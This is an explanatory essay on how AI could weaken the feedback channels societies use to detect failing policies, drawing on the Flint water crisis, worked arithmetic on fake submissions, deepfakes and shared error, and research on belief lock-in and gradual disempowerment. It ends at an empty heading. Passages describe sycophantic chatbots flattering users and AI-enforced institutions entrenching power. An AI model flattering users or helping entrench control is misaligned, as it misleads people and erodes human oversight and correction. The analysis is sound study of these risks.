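# AI and the weakening of the feedback signals societies use to detect mistakes

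## How societies notice that a policy is failing

Governments seldom know in advance how a policy will turn out. They learn from complaints, survey answers, official statistics, newspaper stories, lawsuits and open criticism. A *feedback signal* is information a society can use to tell that a policy is doing harm or missing its aim, and a *channel* is the route that information takes, such as a complaint office or a court. Researchers who study artificial intelligence and government now ask whether AI damages these signals, and whether a society might then keep a failing arrangement that it has the legal power to undo. There is also evidence that AI makes some failures easier to find.

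Before a society can respond sensibly to a harm, someone has to record and report it, people with the power to act have to believe the report, and someone has to trace the harm to its cause. These steps make up the *correction chain*. After lead contaminated the drinking water in Flint, Michigan, every step took place, but slowly, and AI did not contribute to the delay.

### Lead in Flint's water

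On 25 April 2014, Flint, then under a state-appointed emergency manager, switched from Lake Huron water bought from Detroit to water from the Flint River. Officials meant to save money until a new pipeline was ready. The city's treatment plant did not use corrosion control, which keeps old pipes from shedding metal, and lead levels rose in the tap water. About 99,000 people lived in the city.

Soon after Flint, Michigan, switched its water source, residents complained about the water's colour, taste and smell, and about rashes. In October 2014 a General Motors engine plant stopped using the water because it was corroding parts. But nobody can see or taste lead, and its harm showed only faintly in children's blood tests. *Blood Lead Levels Among Children Aged <6 Years* (Kennedy, Yard and colleagues, 2016) reports 74 elevated results among 2,408 tests in the year before the switch (3.1%) and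 84 among 1,694 in the eight months after it (5.0%). No single doctor would have noticed a change of that size. Babies fed on formula mixed with tap water were probably among the most exposed, but only 127 of the 2,408 earlier tests came from children under one. *Management Weaknesses Delayed Response to Flint Water Crisis* (2018), an audit by the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's Office of Inspector General, found that the water system had also failed to keep an inventory of its lead service lines, which it needed to know where to sample.

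Warnings about lead in Flint's water reached officials, but state officials did not believe them. In February 2015 an EPA manager found lead at about seven times the federal limit in one home's water, and in June he described his concerns in a memo. In July a spokesman for the state's environmental regulator told a radio station that anyone worried about lead in the water could relax. According to Michigan Public's *Flint task force report says Gov. Snyder relied on bad information* (2016), a task force appointed by the governor concluded that his office kept relying on wrong information from two state departments even as complaints continued for months and outside evidence mounted.

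Outsiders traced the problem to the water. Researchers from Virginia Tech reported high lead levels in Flint homes in early September 2015. Later that month, doctors at a local hospital announced that the share of young children with elevated blood lead had roughly doubled. In their final figures, it rose from 2.4% to 4.9% inside the city but did not change significantly outside it, where the water had stayed the same. That comparison suggested the water was the cause, but Kennedy and colleagues cautioned that observational data could not show that the change in water supply alone caused the rise.

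The governor changed course in early October 2015, and Flint returned to Detroit water on 16 October, almost eighteen months after switching away from it. WTKR's *Watchdog says lack of EPA oversight helped cause 'catastrophic' Flint water crisis* (2018) reports the inspector general's finding that the EPA had the authority and information to issue an emergency order seven months before it did so in January 2016. By 2018, the public cost of the response had passed $400 million.

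### The main channels

Flint's residents could tell that something was wrong with the water, but it took blood tests and water samples to establish what. Societies need more than one feedback channel to detect most failures, because each channel is suited to a different sort of harm.

| Channel | Good at catching | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints and public comments | Harm that people can feel and connect to a service, often early | Harm nobody can perceive; people who do not write in |
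| Surveys | The experience of people who would never complain | Rare harms; anything the questions leave out |
| Official statistics and monitoring | Small changes spread over many people | Whatever nobody measures; sudden events |
| Journalism | Concealment; links between scattered cases | Places without reporters |
| Courts | Who did what, under which rule, with documents that a judge can compel | Harm to people who cannot afford to sue |
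| Open criticism by scientists, opponents and campaigners | Faults in the official account itself | Matters on which critics lack data or fear punishment |

### Popper's case for criticism

The philosopher Karl Popper made the best-known argument for keeping feedback channels open in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) and *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). Any plan for a society rests on knowledge that may be wrong, and policies have effects that nobody intended. A government can find out whether its plan works only by watching those effects and letting people criticise it. Popper therefore favoured "piecemeal social engineering", meaning small, reversible changes aimed at specific evils. People can compare conditions before and after a small change, but when a government remakes a whole society, so much changes at once that nobody can tell which change did the damage.

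He also had a political argument. Rulers who want to carry out a sweeping plan have to gather power and suppress dissent, and after that they can no longer find out what people really think. This would be true even of a benevolent dictator.

Keeping a policy change small, as Popper advised, was not enough in Flint. The switch to a new water source affected only one city, and officials planned it as temporary, but in January 2015 they turned down an offer to reconnect to the old supply. The small scale made the harm easier to trace, because the city could be compared with suburbs whose water had not changed. But it did not make officials take complaints seriously, and Popper's argument depends on criticism having some effect on the people in charge.

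### Government as a loop

In the 1960s the political scientists David Easton and Karl Deutsch gave the idea a more mechanical form, treating political institutions as systems that take in information, act on it and adjust. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, apply this model to AI. They divide the work of institutions into three stages:

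- **Input:** citizens send demands and information to institutions through votes, public comments, lawsuits, petitions, protest and ordinary dealings with officials.
- **Processing:** legislatures, courts and agencies weigh this material under their own rules and reach decisions.
- **Feedback:** institutions make their decisions known, so that people can interpret them, contest them and adjust what they ask for next.

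In the model, "feedback" goes from institutions to the public. Most feedback signals as defined above go the other way, so they belong to the model's input stage. The loop works only if inputs influence decisions and people can understand the decisions well enough to challenge them.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe six ways AI might cause failures at different points in this loop. AI could make submissions so easy to write that they overwhelm government offices, and fakes so easy to produce that the people who check them can't keep up. Automated decisions could become impossible to audit. Heavy use of a few similar models could shift many people's beliefs towards the same defaults, while assistants that flatter their users could strengthen the beliefs each person already holds. Governments that rent their AI from a handful of developers could end up adopting those developers' values.

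This can happen without any model misbehaving. A thousand polite, plausible comments on a draft regulation may each be harmless but together overwhelm the staff who must read them, and tests of single outputs would not detect the problem. The paper's account of these mechanisms is persuasive, but it is a position paper that offers illustrations and does not measure how far any institution has declined. Two of the mechanisms, convergence and hardening, also work against each other, and the paper acknowledges that it is hard to predict which would prevail.

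### Four suspected causes of damage

The correction chain shows where a failure occurs more precisely than the loop does, because it distinguishes reports that never arrive from those that convince nobody. Researchers suspect four causes of damage, each of which most directly threatens a different step.

*Synthetic media*, meaning text, images, audio or video that AI generates, would keep reports of a failing policy from being believed, because officials and the public could no longer easily tell a true report from a fabricated one. The same technology lets a person caught on a genuine recording call it fake, a benefit known as the *liar's dividend*. It can also cause *contamination*, the presence of fake or machine-made entries in data meant to come from people, and *flooding*, a surge in the number or complexity of submissions that strains the body receiving them.

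Relying on AI for judgement would keep errors from being recorded, because someone who accepts a wrong answer sees no error to record. *Epistemic dependence* means relying on a source for beliefs that one cannot or does not check. It is ordinary and often sensible, and Michigan's governor's office depended on its departments this way during the Flint water crisis. *Automation bias* is the narrower tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. If many people consult the same system, they may also make a *correlated error*, which is the same mistake made by many people who share a source or method. A second opinion from one of them then adds little.

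Opaque automated decisions would prevent people from tracing a policy's failures to their cause. A decision is *opaque* when the people it affects, or those overseeing it, cannot find out how it was made. This problem was central to several scandals over automated welfare decisions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that a court can cross-examine a secretive official, but nobody can yet confirm that the reasoning a model displays is the reasoning it used. There may also be too many decisions to review case by case, and trade secrecy can keep auditors out.

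*Free criticism* here means the ability to find fault with those in power publicly, without punishment and with some chance of being heard. If it weakened, fewer policy failures would be reported, because people who expect to be punished or ignored keep what they know to themselves.

The match between causes and steps is rough. Contamination, for instance, spoils records as well as trust in them.

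### Reversible on paper

On 23 March 2015, seven members of Flint's city council voted to do "all things necessary" to return to Detroit water, but the emergency manager, Gerald Ambrose, had ultimate control over the decision (Michigan Public, 2015). In a statement on the City of Flint's website, Ambrose replied that Flint's water met every federal and state standard, that Detroit's was no safer, and that switching back would cost more than $12 million a year. His refusal would have been reasonable if the water had been as safe as he believed. He could have reversed the policy, but his false belief gave him no reason to.

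*Formal reversibility* is the legal or technical power to undo an arrangement. *Practical correctability* is the likelihood that people will notice an arrangement is failing, find the cause and change it in reasonable time. Flint's water supply was formally reversible throughout those eighteen months, but for most of that time its practical correctability was low.

In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) describe a similar gap in the supervision of AI systems. An organisation can appoint a human reviewer but give that person too little time, evidence or authority to overrule the machine, which they call "fictional human oversight". In their view, the most consequential AI failures may be the ones that, beyond causing errors, weaken a society's capacity to detect and correct them. They present this as a perspective and do not estimate how common such failures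 are.

The distinction matters most for an *AI settlement*, a lasting arrangement about who controls advanced AI, what it may do and who benefits. A treaty or a national licensing law could create one. Its drafters might include a repeal clause to protect against *lock-in*, a state in which some feature of society becomes very hard to change for a very long time. But lock-in could still happen if people never learned that they had reason to use the clause.

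### Better or worse than before

These channels have also failed without AI, as Flint's did. After the 2020 U.S. election, activists sent local election offices so many public records requests that Maricopa County, Arizona, had to divert substantial staff time to finding documents, an example that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite. A channel that works badly today is therefore weak evidence against AI. The relevant question is whether AI makes the channel work better or worse than it did before.

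AI later helped Flint find the pipes it needed to replace. The city had poor records of which homes had lead pipes, so in 2016 and 2017 it used a machine-learning model to choose where to dig. About 80% of those excavations found pipes that needed replacing. A contractor stopped using the model in 2018, and the rate fell to 15% over 10,531 excavations. Some of that drop may be because crews had already dug at the most likely addresses, but the drop is large.

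Institutions also adapt. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) proposes that if AI agents begin to overwhelm public submission systems, developers and the affected institutions should work together directly to contain the problem. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues acknowledge that societies adjusted to the printing press and the internet, but argue that AI leaves only years for an adjustment that once took decades. They also point out that an office that protects itself with complicated forms or paid priority lanes will receive less spam but will also hear less from people with little money or time.

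The evidence comes in several kinds, which are best weighed separately because they support different conclusions. Theory can show that a mechanism would do damage under stated assumptions, but not that the assumptions hold. Only history shows what actually follows when a feedback channel weakens, and the technology was different then. Experiments isolate a cause well, though usually with volunteers over a short period. Counts from working systems measure how much machine-written material has reached a government office, but not whether the office's decisions got worse. Investigators can trace the entire correction chain in a case history, as in Flint, but only for a failure that eventually came to light.

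Monitoring data, which track countries over years, have a related weakness. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) studies whether AI failures reach public recognition, which it calls risk visibility. It measures this by whether the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of such failures, lists any incident for a given country in a given year. A zero may mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody reported it. The study compares each country with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between countries but cannot determine which explanation is correct.

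## Theory: what fake entries, doubt and shared error do to a signal

Simple arithmetic can show how fake entries, doubt and shared error could each weaken a feedback signal. The worked examples use invented inputs, so their results are not estimates of real damage. They show which quantities matter most and how severe these problems would have to be to make a signal useless.

### Fake entries

Suppose a city asks residents about a new water charge and receives 1,000 responses, of which 500 oppose it. A program wrote 200 of the responses, and officials can't tell which. If all 200 fakes opposed the charge, 300 of the 800 real respondents opposed it, or 37.5%. If all 200 supported it, 500 of the 800 real respondents opposed it, or 62.5%. Officials who know only the totals can't tell whether most real respondents support or oppose the charge.

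In general, if *o* is the observed share opposed and *f* is the share of responses that are fake, the true share among real respondents lies between

(*o* − *f*) / (1 − *f*) and *o* / (1 − *f*).

A result below 0 counts as 0, and one above 100% counts as 100%. If half the responses are fake and the observed result is an even split, the range is 0 to 100%, so officials learn nothing from the responses.

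Collecting more responses would reduce random error but would not narrow this range, because its width depends only on *o* and *f*. Lopsided results are much more robust than close ones.

| Share of fakes | Range if 50% appear opposed | Range if 70% appear opposed | Range if 90% appear opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47–53% | 68–74% | 89–95% |
| 20% | 37.5–62.5% | 62.5–87.5% | 87.5–100% |
| 50% | 0–100% | 40–100% | 80–100% |

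A majority is certain to be real if the observed share is above 50% plus half the share of fakes. With 20% fakes, the threshold is 60%.

The econometricians Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski studied bounds of this kind in 1995, according to *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020). *Skip sequencing* (2008), a paper on questionnaire design, notes that the underlying model is uninformative without an upper limit on the share of errors. Officials therefore need a credible upper limit on the number of fakes, but they don't have to identify each one. AI probably makes that limit harder to set because it can vary the wording of letters, and identical letters used to reveal a campaign.

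The range widens if real people let a chatbot answer for them, because their own opinions are then missing. Suppose 200 of the city's 1,000 respondents were residents who did this. The share of all 1,000 who are opposed could then be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

These are worst cases. Someone who pays for fake responses usually wants a particular answer, and officials who know which answer can correct for it. If they knew that all 200 fakes opposed the charge, they could calculate that real opposition was exactly 37.5%. For staff who read submissions for new facts and arguments instead of counting opinions, fakes waste time more than they reduce accuracy. Officials can also give the consultation less weight and survey a random sample of households, but this also reduces the influence of real residents who wrote in.

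A campaign can do damage without persuading anyone. *Troll Farms* (2024) models a sender who replaces some of the informative messages voters would have received with uninformative ones. The sender can make voters' beliefs less accurate, and knowing the truth would not help the sender do better.

### Doubt about real evidence

Fakes can also weaken genuine evidence. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 building inspectors, 50 take bribes. Footage of a bribe comes to light for 45 of the 50 (90%). Misleading footage also appears for 1% of the 950 honest inspectors, an average of 9.5. Someone who sees such footage of an inspector and knows these rates should put the chance of guilt at about 83%.

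Now suppose that fakes become easy to make, and convincing footage appears of 30% of the honest inspectors. There are then 285 innocent people on film and the same 45 guilty ones, so the chance that an inspector on film is guilty falls to about 14%, even though the genuine recordings haven't changed.

The strength of the evidence depends on its *likelihood ratio*, which is how often the evidence appears when the accusation is true divided by how often it appears when the accusation is false. In the example, this ratio drops from 90 to 3. Most of the damage happens while fakes are still rare. If only 5% of honest inspectors appeared in fakes, the chance of guilt would already be down to about 49%.

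The philosopher Don Fallis argues in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) that realistic fakes reduce how much information videos carry to viewers. Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, explains Fallis's comparison with snakes. A coral snake's colouring warns predators that it is venomous, but the warning carries less information where harmless king snakes look similar.

Harris extends the argument to fake news reports, fraudulent science and fake people online, but argues that fakes weaken only the evidence they resemble, and only for audiences they would convince. A video of a politician using a slur is more vulnerable than one of the same politician offering a platitude, although both are equally easy to fake. This threatens feedback signals, because people have a motive to fabricate footage of official failure. In Harris's view, fakes don't have to be numerous to weaken evidence. It is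 enough that they probably exist.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the same kind of calculation to define the liar's dividend as one minus the probability that viewers should assign to a genuine recording being real when it lacks a digital signature. Unforgeable signatures would remove the dividend for signed recordings, but once most authentic recordings had signatures, people would trust unsigned ones less. A witness with an old phone, or a whistleblower who strips identifying data from a file, might then find it harder to convince anyone.

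The inspector example leaves out most of what people do with a suspicious video, such as asking who filmed it and looking for other evidence. Suppose investigators also find a bank record that is ten times as likely to exist if the inspector took a bribe. That record raises the chance of guilt from 14% to about 61%, even with fakes at 30%. In Flint, water samples and children's blood tests pointed to the same problem, and a flaw in one would not have explained the other's results.

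Some philosophers think the danger is overstated for this sort of reason. Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, argues that deepfakes look much less worrying in light of the social norms that govern recordings, and that manipulated photographs set important precedents. Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), replying to Fallis in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, accept that fakes produce more false positives but dispute the size of the threat. Both replies are reasonable where people have time to check, but less helpful when a recording comes out two days before a vote, or when the person with the power to act would prefer not to believe it. Experiments can test whether false claims of fakery persuade people.

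### Shared error

Checking several sources works only if they don't all fail together. Suppose five reviewers examine a benefits decision, and each misses a given error 30% of the time. If their misses are independent, all five miss it 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). Now suppose that in half of all cases the five adopt the judgement of one AI system, which also misses 30% of errors. In those cases they all miss the error whenever the system does, so across all cases the five miss it together about 15% of the time.

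Each reviewer is as accurate as before, so a manager who tested them one at a time would find no decline, even though the office is now about 60 times as likely to let an error through.

| How the five reviewers work | Each reviewer's miss rate | All five miss |
|---|---|---|
| Never consult AI | 30% | 0.24% |
| All adopt one AI's judgement in the same half of cases | 30% | 15% |
| Each decides separately, half the time, to adopt it | 30% | 3.5% |
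| As in the second row, but the AI misses only 10% of errors | 20% | 5.1% |
| As in the second row, but one reviewer never consults AI | 30% | 4.6% |

A better AI only partly solves the problem. An AI that misses only 10% of errors makes every reviewer more accurate, but all five miss the same error 21 times as often as they would without AI. Keeping one reviewer away from the AI helps slightly more than cutting the share of errors the AI misses by two-thirds.

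The damage is smaller if the office decides by majority vote. Five independent reviewers reach a wrong majority about 16% of the time, and sharing an AI in half of cases raises that to 23%. They mostly lose the lone dissenter. That matters for feedback signals because one person who notices a failure can be enough to start a correction, provided others listen.

The example breaks the independence condition in the best-known theorem about group judgement. The Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 theorem concerns a group voting on a question with one right and one wrong answer. If each member is more likely than not to be right, all are equally competent, and their judgements are independent, then a larger group is more likely to reach a correct majority, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows. Secret ballots do not secure independence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's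 *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, because people who never speak to one another can still make the same mistake after reading the same misleading report. A widely used AI system would also expose many people to the same errors.

In *Bridging Dependence*, Karge (2026) analyses groups whose members each follow a shared source with some fixed probability and otherwise judge for themselves. If members judging for themselves are right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the theorem Karge uses guarantees that a very large group will get the answer right only if each member follows the source less than about 29% of the time. If the source is no more accurate than the members, this threshold corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.08 between any two votes. Above the threshold, adding people can make the group less reliable. Suppose reviewers follow an AI half the time. When the AI is wrong,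 each reviewer is wrong 65% of the time, so a larger group is more likely to reach the wrong majority. A very large group is then right only as often as the AI is.

Shared error also makes agreement weaker evidence that a verdict is right. Five independent reviewers would be unanimous in about 17% of cases, and their unanimous verdicts would be wrong only 1.4% of the time. If all five relied on the same AI in half of cases, they would be unanimous 59% of the time, and those verdicts would be wrong about a quarter of the time. The office would look more confident and less divided to an outsider.

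An overseer could use that change as a warning. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often independent advisers should disagree. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, at least two dissent about 61% of the time, even though the majority is almost never wrong. If a real panel disagrees much less than expected, after allowing for easy questions and advisers of unequal skill, its members probably share errors. Asking several AI systems may not restore independence. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the errors of nine AI judges overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes.

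The arithmetic in the five-reviewer example assumes that reviewers adopt the AI's answer without checking it and never discuss the case. Reviewers who use the AI to find problems and then examine the file themselves might catch more errors than they did before.

### Beliefs that circulate between people and AI

In the examples so far, the AI's errors come from outside the group. But AI systems learn from what people write, and people then learn from AI. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when beliefs keep passing back and forth this way.

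In their model, a group tries to estimate an unknown number. In every round, each member takes a fresh, imperfect measurement and learns the current beliefs of the members they trust, along with how confident those members are. Each member then combines all of this, treating what they hear as new evidence. A table records how much weight each member gives to every other.

The result depends on that table's *spectral radius*, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. In the long run, confidence is multiplied by this factor each round as it passes around the group. If the factor is below 1, everyone's estimate is certain to approach the truth. If it is above 1, at least one member has no chance of ever settling on the truth, and for many trust tables this is true of every member.

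This happens because evidence from a member's own measurements grows linearly, while recycled belief grows exponentially. After 100 rounds, a member has 100 times as much evidence from their own measurements as after one, but a loop that multiplies confidence by 1.1 each round has multiplied it almost 14,000-fold. Recycled belief then far outweighs fresh evidence, and the group stays fixed on whatever it believed early on.

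For one AI and many users who do not talk to each other, the condition for this lock-in is simple:

number of users × weight the AI gives each user × weight each user gives the AI > 1.

A weight of 1 means trusting another person's belief as much as one's own. With 100 users, the condition looks easy to meet because both weights need only be slightly above 0.1. Qiu and colleagues caution that it may not hold automatically for very large groups, because people tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows.

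In the theorem, "false" means only that the frozen belief is not exactly right. The theorem does not specify how wrong the belief is, and a group with good early evidence might freeze very close to the truth. The greater worry for correcting policy is that later evidence hardly counts. If a policy worked at first and then began to fail, people in such a loop might receive accurate reports of the failure and barely change their minds.

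The result depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that users count their own opinion twice, because they treat the AI's answer as independent when it partly repeats what they already think. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) finds a similar effect with a single user. Someone who reasons correctly but mistakes a flattering chatbot's evidence for independent evidence becomes more confident without getting closer to the truth.

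People or systems that discount repeated reports would weaken the loop. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) trained language models to do this and tested them in three rounds of a simulated loop, in which AI reports and human messages repeated old evidence. Average errors on three measures, including the models' response to new evidence afterwards, fell by 65% to 91%. No people took part, but the result suggests lock-in depends heavily on whether anyone tracks where a claim came from.

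The other assumption is that trust stays high. Qiu and colleagues show that lock-in still occurs if trust varies between users and changes slowly, as long as total trust stays above the threshold by a fixed margin. Users who repeatedly caught the AI in errors might trust it less, and if trust fell far enough and stayed there, the group would drift back towards the truth. Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that fact-checking, and AI abilities that do not come from human opinion, would counteract lock-in.

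They tested the idea with simulations in which 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played members of the public. These agents repeatedly consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which drew its views from the agents themselves. Opinion converged near one extreme on all four topics, which came from a Reddit debating forum. The agents' instructions described the authority as an expert and required agents to take an unambiguous stance, which probably helped to produce this result. The topics were also matters of opinion, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, and no new evidence arrived during the runs. The simulations therefore show opinions converging, but they don't show that a group would hold on to a false belief against the evidence.

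Qiu and colleagues also analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They measured the variety of ideas in users' own messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Variety on those subjects fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of three model updates, although some other measures gave a different result for the last one. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, all six measures showed a decline after updates, but only two declines were statistically significant.

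Qiu and colleagues describe this evidence as preliminary and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. Chat logs also measure belief only indirectly. A person may raise fewer subjects with a chatbot because they have learned what it is useful for, without changing their opinions.

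## Theory: why a reversible AI arrangement might never be reversed

The lock-in theorem of Qiu and colleagues concerns beliefs that freeze. A society could also keep a failing AI settlement while everyone's mind stayed open, because the people able to end it never learned that it was failing. That argument rests on five premises:

1. Any AI settlement will contain mistakes.
2. People correct a mistake only when they can see that something has gone wrong.
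3. AI weakens the channels that make failures visible.
4. People who see no reason to reverse an arrangement leave their power to reverse it unused.
5. The longer an arrangement lasts, the harder it becomes to reverse.

If all five are true, a settlement could go on failing for decades, or permanently, with its repeal clause intact.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute. The philosopher William MacAskill supports it with history in *Viatopia* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies how societies might handle very advanced AI. He writes that people in every generation have felt sure they knew what a perfect society looked like, and that their descendants found the errors obvious. In *Better Futures* (2025), he concludes that committing today to one particular vision would be a great mistake. Flint's emergency manager, who believed the water was safe, is an example of premise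 4.

Whether premise 5 holds depends more on the case. Ten years after a government hands benefit decisions to an AI system, the staff who used to make them may have left. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) predicts that firms and workers will stop investing in human skills as soon as they think AI will replace those skills, which could be well before it does. But delay can also make reversal easier, because evidence accumulates and alternatives may get cheaper.

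Premise 3 is an empirical claim, and the least certain of the five. *The Chancellor Trap* supports it with a historical model and a small test. Emperors in Tang dynasty China used palace eunuchs to carry urgent military messages. The eunuchs gradually gained the authority to decide which reports the emperor saw first, and therefore which problems he treated as urgent, although he kept all his formal powers. An AI system that ranks and summarises documents for a minister would have a similar influence.

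The test covers ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. When a country's online public services improved by 0.1 on a United Nations index that runs from 0 to 1, the chance that the AI Incident Database listed any failure there in the following year fell by about 10 percentage points. The estimate is imprecise, and the index measures how far governments have moved services online, not how much AI they use.

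### How long a failure would last

Suppose a settlement is doing harm. Each year there is a 0.8 chance that someone notices the harm, a 0.8 chance that investigators then trace it to the settlement, and a 0.5 chance that the government then fixes it. The chance that all three happen in one year is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.32, so the average wait is 1/0.32, or about three years. Halving each of the first two chances reduces the total to 0.08 and lengthens the average wait to 12.5 years, even though the government has the same legal power and is just as willing to use it.

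| | Strong channels | Weakened channels |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance that someone notices the harm | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Chance that investigators then trace it | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Chance that the government then fixes it | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average wait for a remedy | 3.1 years | 12.5 years |
| Chance that the failure outlasts ten years | 2% | 43% |
| Chance that it is permanent, if the chance of a fix shrinks by a tenth each year | 3% | 44% |

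If these chances stay constant, someone is certain to fix the failure eventually, so a failure can become permanent only if premise 5 holds. In the last row of the table, the government's 0.5 chance of fixing a failure falls by a tenth each year, to 0.45 in the second year and 0.405 in the third, because the settlement becomes harder to undo. Nearly all failures still end when the channels are strong, but almost half never end when the channels are weakened.

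The example also assumes that society starts over each year, so a harm that is noticed but not traced has to be noticed again. If people kept what they had learned and resumed each year at the step where they had got stuck, the average wait would be 2.5 years with strong channels and 5 years with weakened ones. Weakening the channels would then double the wait instead of quadrupling it. Archives, court records and reporters who cover a subject for years are therefore a partial defence even when new signals are poor.

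### Lock-in by design and lock-in by unnoticed failure

Most writing on AI and lock-in concerns people who want an arrangement to last. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen set of goals for millions of years. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

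Such an institution would store its goals in AI systems able to judge new situations, and keep error-corrected copies of them in many places. If the working systems began to drift from their purpose, it could start up an unaltered copy and ask it for a ruling. AI would also replace the officials and soldiers who might otherwise rebel. To be safe from outsiders, the institution would need the backing of most of the world's economic and military power. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are more confident that the goals can be stored than that AI systems can be made to hold them reliably. They also stress that they are assessing what is feasible and do not estimate how likely it is.

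They list foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technology, and rebellion as things that have destabilised governments in the past. Any of these could end a bad arrangement even if nobody had worked out what was wrong with it. A society that had eliminated all four would depend much more heavily on noticing its own mistakes, and so on the feedback signals that reveal them.

MacAskill extends this work in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He uses the term for effects that could easily have turned out otherwise, last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably change how good the future is. Such effects could come from institutions enforced by AGI, leaders who never die, or a single country that comes to dominate the world. Control need not be permanent at first. Leaders who could secure their position for 10 years might use that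 time to secure another 20, and then another 40, a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity".

MacAskill has a reservation about the word "lock-in" because it suggests a state that nobody can leave. In some of the cases that worry him most, the people in power could change course at any time but never want to, usually because the arrangement suits them. He adds that a dictator might never have to hear an opposing view, so poor feedback could contribute even in these cases.

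Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of human influence that nobody plans. Governments serve their citizens partly because they need people to pay taxes, staff the police and army, and apply the law, and people in those jobs can refuse an order. If AI did most of this work, governments could live on taxes from AI profits and rely on machines for security. The paper compares such governments to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their people. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law was.

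Missing information is only part of the reason an AI arrangement might never be reversed. Kulveit and colleagues expect economic growth, lower crime and better public services to hide the change at first. In their scenario, even citizens who noticed it might no longer have the bargaining power to stop it, since a strike or a tax revolt achieves little against a government that doesn't need their labour or their money.

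The five premises describe a narrower problem, in which people would reverse the settlement if they knew its effects. Where officials are willing to act but don't know about those effects, accurate statistics might be enough. Statistics would do little to remove a ruler who intends to stay, and limits on that ruler's power would matter more. The two problems can reinforce each other, because a group that wants to keep power has a reason to damage the channels that report its failures.

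### Correction without good signals

Some harms, such as a long blackout or a collapse in wages, are so large that everyone affected would notice them without surveys or newspapers, although censorship has sometimes hidden even famines from those with the power to respond. In the example with weakened channels, the average wait falls from 12.5 years to 5 if someone is certain to notice the harm. Most of the remaining delay comes from tracing the harm to its cause, since people who know they are worse off may still blame the wrong thing.

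Other harms would be harder to see because they involve something that didn't happen, such as a medical treatment never reaching the market because of a badly designed licensing rule. The loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe would also be hard to detect. They propose tracking measures such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, but acknowledge that many social systems have no outside reference point to measure against. A sceptic could fairly ask whether a rich, safe population with less influence has suffered a failure at all. The worry is that such a population would have little protection if conditions later worsened.

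Unhappy voters can remove a government without anyone diagnosing the problem. Suppose the weakened case also includes a 5% chance each year that a new government scraps the settlement for unrelated reasons. The average wait then falls from 12.5 years to about 8. That is an improvement, but a settlement that worked well would be just as likely to be scrapped this way. New governments also often keep what they inherit, especially if it is a treaty or the main parties all supported it.

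Comparison with other countries is a better substitute for domestic signals, because it can show that an alternative works. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because people in freer countries were visibly richer and happier. But a worldwide AI settlement would leave no outside country for comparison. MacAskill similarly argues that a world government would lose the pressure to change that rivals now provide. Even separate national settlements would offer a poor comparison if they all relied on the same few AI models and shared those models' errors.

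Rivalry can also push governments in the wrong direction. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to hand more functions to AI because competitors are doing so. A government that compared its country with stronger rivals might conclude that it should automate faster, even if that was bad for its citizens. Comparison is most useful when people can see how well life is going in other countries, as well as how powerful those countries are.

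Another objection is that some commitments ought to be hard to reverse. Few people would want a ban on weapons of mass destruction to lapse because of a bad year in politics. Damaged signals strengthen this objection, since fabricated evidence of failure could persuade a government to abandon an arrangement that was working. The five premises concern only failures that people miss, but false alarms are also a danger, and they do more harm when an arrangement is very easy to reverse.

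MacAskill tries to accommodate both concerns with *viatopia*, his name for an intermediate stage from which a society could steer towards one of the best futures open to it without knowing in advance what that future looks like. He contrasts this with Popper's piecemeal approach, which he thinks gives too little guidance about priorities when many huge problems arrive at once. Viatopia would keep the risk of catastrophe very low and many options open, and would arrange public debate so that better arguments win over time. But MacAskill also wants its structures to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman similarly suggest that an institution might resist every source of change except a few approved ones, such as democratic voting.

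This answer is sensible as long as people entrench the means of correction and leave particular policies open to change. Protecting free elections or an independent statistics office for a very long time makes other mistakes easier to fix. But these institutions can fail too. If voters all came to depend on the same faulty source, a voting system that no one could change would still put their errors into effect.

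### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

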